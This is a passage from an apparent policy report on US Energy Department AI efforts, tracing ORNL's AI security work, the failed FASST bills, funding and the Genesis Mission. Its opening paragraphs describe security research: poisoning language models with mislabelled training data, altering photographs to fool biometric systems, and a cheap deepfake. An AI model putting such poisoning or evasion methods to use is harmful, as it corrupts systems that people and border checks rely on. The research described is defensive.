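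The centre's subjects include data poisoning, or planting false training data, which Gleason had described to the senators. If a program learns to recognize malicious software from labelled examples, an attacker who slips malicious code into the examples labelled "safe" teaches it to let similar code through. Begoli said in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's feature that the team had published a paper in which it poisoned large language models so that they misclassified certain text. The attack is hard to detect afterwards because the model may behave normally on everything else.

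In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model intact and alters its input. Begoli's group altered a passport-style photograph of him so that a person would still recognize him but a biometric system identified him as someone else. He said human traffickers already use this technique. He had recently flown from Charlotte to London without a person checking his passport, but adding a human check would not necessarily help, because the photograph is altered so that a border guard would see nothing wrong with it.

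The group also tested how easily someone could make a deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person. Sudarshan Srinivasan, a colleague of Begoli's, used a YouTube video of one of Begoli's talks to make a convincing fake whose face and voice blended the two men's. Begoli said it cost about $20 and took two hours in 2024, and the tools have improved since. He thought detection usually comes too late and that public education might be the most effective defence.

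All three demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but they show less about how likely it is to succeed. An agency that runs border gates would want to know what share of altered photographs get through, on which systems, and whether a defence that stops them also turns away honest travellers. CAISER lists security evaluations "at scale" among its aims, and FASST money could have expanded this kind of work.

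Begoli expected AI security to become one of the most important fields in AI over the next five to ten years, and he worried about whether enough people would work in it.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

ORNL's role became more definite under the Genesis Mission, which replaced FASST. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* lists four "core systems": two new supercomputers called Lux and Discovery, the American Science Cloud, and a network of autonomous laboratories. The supercomputers and the cloud continue FASST's plans for computing and shared data, and the autonomous laboratories continue one of its main applications.

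The Department of Energy (2025) announced the new machines on 27 October, four weeks before President Trump signed the order that created Genesis, so they are not strictly a product of that mission. DOE planned to deploy Lux in early 2026 through a new kind of partnership in which AMD shares the cost, but getting researchers onto the machine took somewhat longer. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described Lux as still under construction and gave October 2026 as the expected date for the first funded projects to start using it. In November Lux entered the world ranking in 14th place, at 220.79 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's speed.

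For AI, Lux is much closer to Frontier than the ranking suggests. It has more than 4,000 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs ORNL's supercomputers. The 14 terabytes that fill 219 GPUs on Frontier would fit on 49 of Lux's, or seven nodes. Lux can do up to 20 billion billion training operations a second. Frontier's theoretical maximum is about 14 billion billion, but at higher precision, so the comparison overstates Lux's advantage. Researchers can run a simulation on Frontier, save the results to storage that both machines share, and train a model on them with Lux. This is a working version of the chain from data to models that FASST described, at least for simulation data.

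The partnership got Lux built quickly, but in exchange it gave up half of the machine's time. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the rest is for AMD and for customers, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period. Stevens had wanted enough capacity for 200,000 researchers a day. If that many people shared the Genesis half of Lux, each would get about 70 GPU-hours a year, which is plenty for querying a trained model but far too little for training one.

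Discovery is the larger project and the intended successor to Frontier, and DOE is buying it in the traditional way. Electronics360 reports that it should come online in 2028 and open to users in 2029. It will use a newer generation of AMD processors, and Biefeldt (2025), in *ORNL confirmed to play major role in federal ‘Genesis Mission’*, says it will perform significantly better than Frontier. Three years is a long wait in AI, so DOE will probably need more machines like Lux before then. Frontier remains useful in the meantime. AMD, which has an interest in promoting Frontier, reports that scientists have used it to cut one analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute.

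Tourassi leads the development of the American Science Cloud, which is meant to give researchers across DOE shared access to computing and data. In *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*, GovCIO Media & Research reports that she sees both cultural and technical barriers to connecting the laboratories, and that researchers are adopting what she calls a "One DOE" mindset. The cultural barrier may be the harder one. A scientist who has spent years collecting neutron data has little reason to spend months preparing it for others to use unless DOE pays for the time or gives credit for the work. FASST would have faced the same problem with its repository.

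ORNL's list of core systems has no counterpart to FASST's risk programme. Lux's security controls permit export-controlled data, and the computing facility plans to add stronger controls for military technology and health records. But Lux is not for classified work, such as testing a model on nuclear weapons secrets.

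## What Congress did, and what replaced FASST

FASST needed new money that only Congress could provide. Senators Manchin and Murkowski introduced the FASST bill, S. 4664, on 10 July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended six months later. The energy committee had already removed the $2.4 billion a year that most accounts still cite.

### A $12 billion bill

The version the U.S. Senate received in July authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It required DOE to set up at least eight AI research centres at its laboratories and give each at least $30 million a year, or at least $240 million a year in total. At least a tenth of the money, another $240 million a year, had to go to education and training. DOE could have divided the remaining $1.92 billion or so a year as it chose among the data, computers, models and risk programme.

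These rules made sense at $2.4 billion but not at much lower sums. The training share would have shrunk with the appropriation, while the minimum for the centres was fixed. If Congress had appropriated only $300 million a year, the centres and training would have taken $270 million of it and left $30 million for everything else.

*Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024) lists the bill's main provisions but not its $2.4 billion cost. In it, Murkowski said that AI could speed up permits for large energy and mineral projects in Alaska, her home state.

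### The September hearing

Manchin opened the hearing of 12 September with two endorsements of the bill. One was a letter from the chip and computer makers AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Micron. The other was a statement from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE's research budget. AMD and HPE had built Frontier, and Intel and HPE had built Aurora. These companies were experts in building such machines, but they also had a financial interest in the bill, which directed DOE to buy more of them.

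Manchin also showed the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources a chart in which China had 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States had 13%. He took this as a measure of how far behind the United States was. Kaushik said later in the hearing that no single measure gives a full picture, and that American companies undisputedly had the most capable models. Four months before most Americans first heard of DeepSeek, he added that the Chinese company, formerly a financial firm, was producing very competitive models.

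Manchin worried that the government would pay for the same work twice. He suspected that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had sent money to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds research at universities, to recreate what DOE already had. Fu replied that the agencies were complementary because NSF trains people and gives grants across the country, while DOE uses large teams and large machines on particular problems. Gleason agreed, and Kaushik added that DOE's laboratories do national security work, while NSF concentrates on basic research without near-term applications.

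This is a sensible division of labour, but two of the three witnesses worked for DOE or one of its laboratories, and nobody from NSF testified. The witnesses' own example also involved overlap, since both agencies provide computing for AI research. The agencies avoided competing over the National AI Research Resource because NSF led the pilot and DOE lent it Summit.

Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, spoke mostly about Chinese espionage. He said a branch of Chinese intelligence with about 100,000 agents kept the laboratories under constant surveillance, and that DOE had "failed to take the China threat seriously". He was also angry that DOE had classified a study of its own counterintelligence work after receiving an unclassified version. Fu answered that DOE screens foreign researchers, limits what they can access once inside, and bans participation in foreign governments'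 talent recruitment schemes.

Kaushik wanted tighter rules but credited DOE with being ahead of other agencies. He also warned against shutting out foreigners. By his figures, 59% of top AI researchers worked in the United States, but only about 20% had earned their undergraduate degrees there. FASST would have made it harder to tighten the rules while staying open to foreigners, because DOE would have gathered its data in one place and could hardly have filled hundreds of AI jobs without recruiting people born abroad.

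Electricity took up much of the rest of the hearing. Davidson (2024), in *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use*, reported that senators pressed DOE on the strain AI puts on the grid. Manchin cited a forecast from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. PJM found that plants with 40 gigawatts of capacity might close by 2030, with only 30 gigawatts of equivalent capacity to replace them. Kaushik said that a large new data centre in Virginia could wait seven years to connect to the grid. Fu pointed out that data centres' demand was growing from a very low base and that the shortages were mainly local.

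FASST's own computers would have been a small part of the problem. PJM's 10-gigawatt shortfall equals the power used by nearly 480 machines like Frontier. The bill would have required DOE to report to Congress on data centres' electricity demand within a year. It would also have given federal energy regulators 18 months to start work on a rule requiring grid companies to share and use better methods, including AI where appropriate, for processing connection requests. The rule might have shortened the queue, but it would not have added generating capacity.

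### What the committee removed

Manchin was already worried about the cost of new legislation. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Opening Statement* (2024), prepared for a meeting on 26 September, he called himself "particularly proud" of the AI bill and also wrote that he would not let bills that cost the government money leave the committee without a way to pay for them. The national debt had passed $35 trillion that summer.

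The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources approved S. 4664 on 19 November, at its last meeting of that Congress. It cleared 75 bills that day, according to its *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024). The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) lists the AI bill alongside bills to designate a Churchill museum as a landmark and change the boundary of a park in California.

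The version the committee reported to the full U.S. Senate two days later authorizes no specific sum for FASST. The committee struck the $2.4 billion, the minimum for each centre and the 10% share for training. It kept the programme, the eight centres and a requirement to hire and train at least 500 researchers. It also told DOE to devote at least one centre to applied energy and to consider spreading the centres across different regions.

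The committee issued no written report, so the cuts have no official explanation. Manchin's concern about the debt is a likely reason, though he did not name this bill when he set out his condition. The sponsors probably made the cuts themselves, since the Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, a draft replacement for the whole bill, is in Manchin's and Murkowski's names.

Congress could still have funded FASST under the new version, because it can appropriate money for a programme even if the law creating it gives no figure. But the bill would have required DOE to open eight centres and hire 500 people without indicating what Congress thought this should cost. If the appropriators had provided no extra money, DOE would have had to take it from other work.

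The committee did authorize "such sums as may be necessary" for a new section on foreign visitors, without setting an amount. According to the section, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. DOE's intelligence office would have written a policy for assessing visitors from countries that threaten national security, and warned laboratories about risky visitors. A laboratory could have ignored a warning, but DOE would have had to tell Congress every quarter how often that happened.

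Many summaries of S. 4664 don't reflect that the bill lost its funding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct but still describes it as allocating $2.4 billion a year.

The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 21 November and was still there when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Manchin, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

### A smaller bill in the House

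The House had its own bill, H.R. 9671, from Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) repeats many passages from the Senate bill but does not include the name FASST. It would have authorized $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate's original figure, for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, for a total of $1.8 billion.

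| | Senate bill as introduced, July 2024 | Senate bill as reported, November 2024 | House bill as introduced, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for 5 years | No figure | $300 million a year for 6 years |
| Research centres | At least 8, each with at least $30 million a year | At least 8, with no minimum funding | At least 2 institutes |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | No number; DOE "may" hire and train them |
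| AI risks | Evaluation programme; taxonomy with 7 listed risks | Evaluation programme; taxonomy with 9 listed risks | Taxonomy with no listed risks; research on safety |

The House bill was weaker on dangerous capabilities. It required a taxonomy of risks but let DOE decide what went in it, and it had no separate programme to evaluate AI systems. But it required DOE to follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, which would have given the two departments a common approach. It also addressed Manchin's worry about duplication by requiring DOE to coordinate its shared data and computing with NSF.

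The House science committee approved the bill on 25 September, a week after its introduction, as ARI's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* (2024) reported. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720* records that the committee passed it by voice vote, with amendments. The bill did not advance beyond the committee. Williams lost his seat that November and became head of NNSA in 2025.

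The House version was more realistic because it named a sum that Congress might plausibly have provided. The Senate committee's final version had a larger programme but did not specify a sum.

### The money that never came

Different committees handled appropriations on a separate timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2024) describes what each side wanted for fiscal year 2025. The Office of Science, which would have done much of FASST's work, had $8.24 billion in 2024.

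| Proposal for 2025 | Office of Science | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's request | $8.583 billion | +$343 million |
| House committee | $8.390 billion | +$150 million |
| Senate committee | $8.600 billion | +$360 million |

At $2.4 billion a year, FASST would have equalled 29% of the office's budget. The Senate committee's increase would have covered only 15% of that amount, and only if every other programme in the office had received no increase. DOE could not easily have found the rest elsewhere, since the Senate committee proposed $2.124 billion more for the entire department, including nuclear weapons and the clean-up of old weapons sites, and the House committee proposed a cut of $312 million. The House report came from Chuck Fleischmann, whose Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge, so hostility to the laboratories is an unlikely explanation.

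Neither committee's bill became law. On 15 March 2025, nearly halfway through the fiscal year, President Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. The Office of Science stayed at $8.24 billion, the amount Congress had set on 9 March 2024, two months before Turk announced FASST. Congress never appropriated any money for FASST by name.

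Congress funded some of the same work under another name. In July 2025, the tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave DOE $150 million to prepare the laboratories' scientific data for AI and to start building AI models for science and engineering. The original Senate bill would have authorized 16 times as much for a single year, but an authorization does not itself provide money to spend.

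### The Genesis Mission

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed much of the mandate behind FASST. On 24 November he signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs DOE to build an "American Science and Security Platform" out of the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, foundation models for particular fields and robotic laboratories, nearly all of which resembles what FASST's planners had in mind.

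The Genesis order set shorter deadlines than the FASST bill, which allowed three years. It gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. Genesis also relies more openly on companies. In December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The partnerships suit the short deadlines because a laboratory can adapt a commercial model much faster than it can train its own.

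The order dropped FASST's programme for evaluating AI risks. Its security rules cover classified information, supply chains, cyberattacks and the vetting of users. They protect the platform from spies and saboteurs, but DOE could comply with all of them and still build a model that gives an authorized user dangerous help with a pathogen. The omission is serious because biotechnology and nuclear energy are among the order's priority fields. NNSA and the Commerce Department continued to test models separately, which reduces the risk, but the order does not require the people who build models for Genesis to check them for the abilities on the Senate's list.

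Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill would restore DOE's role in testing, but not the rest of FASST. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation rather than the energy committee, which had handled the FASST bill and knows DOE's laboratories best.

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so Genesis began with money DOE already had. The department announced investments of about $320 million in December 2025, and the mission had 297 projects in its first year. Critics have accused DOE of diverting money from other research to pay for them, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, has responded to the accusation.

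Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as diversion. Suppose DOE has $10 million for fusion research and reserves it for projects that use AI. The money still goes to fusion, but a physicist who has no use for AI in an experiment can no longer apply for it. A fair test would compare what each field received before and after Genesis, and how much of that was open to work without AI. New money on the scale of the original Senate bill would have avoided most of this conflict.

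Companies have also offered the mission AI tools and computing credits valued at $2.4 billion. This equals one year of the original FASST authorization, but none of it is federal money. Scientists can use the credits to run models on a company's computers, but not to pay someone to label thirty years of neutron data or repair a robot. A credit's face value is also usually higher than its cost to the company. Laboratories that build their work around free tools may face a large bill when the credits run out.

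Another weakness Genesis shares with FASST is that it started without a law of its own. Trump ended Biden's AI order by signing an order, and a later president could end Genesis the same way unless Congress writes it into law.
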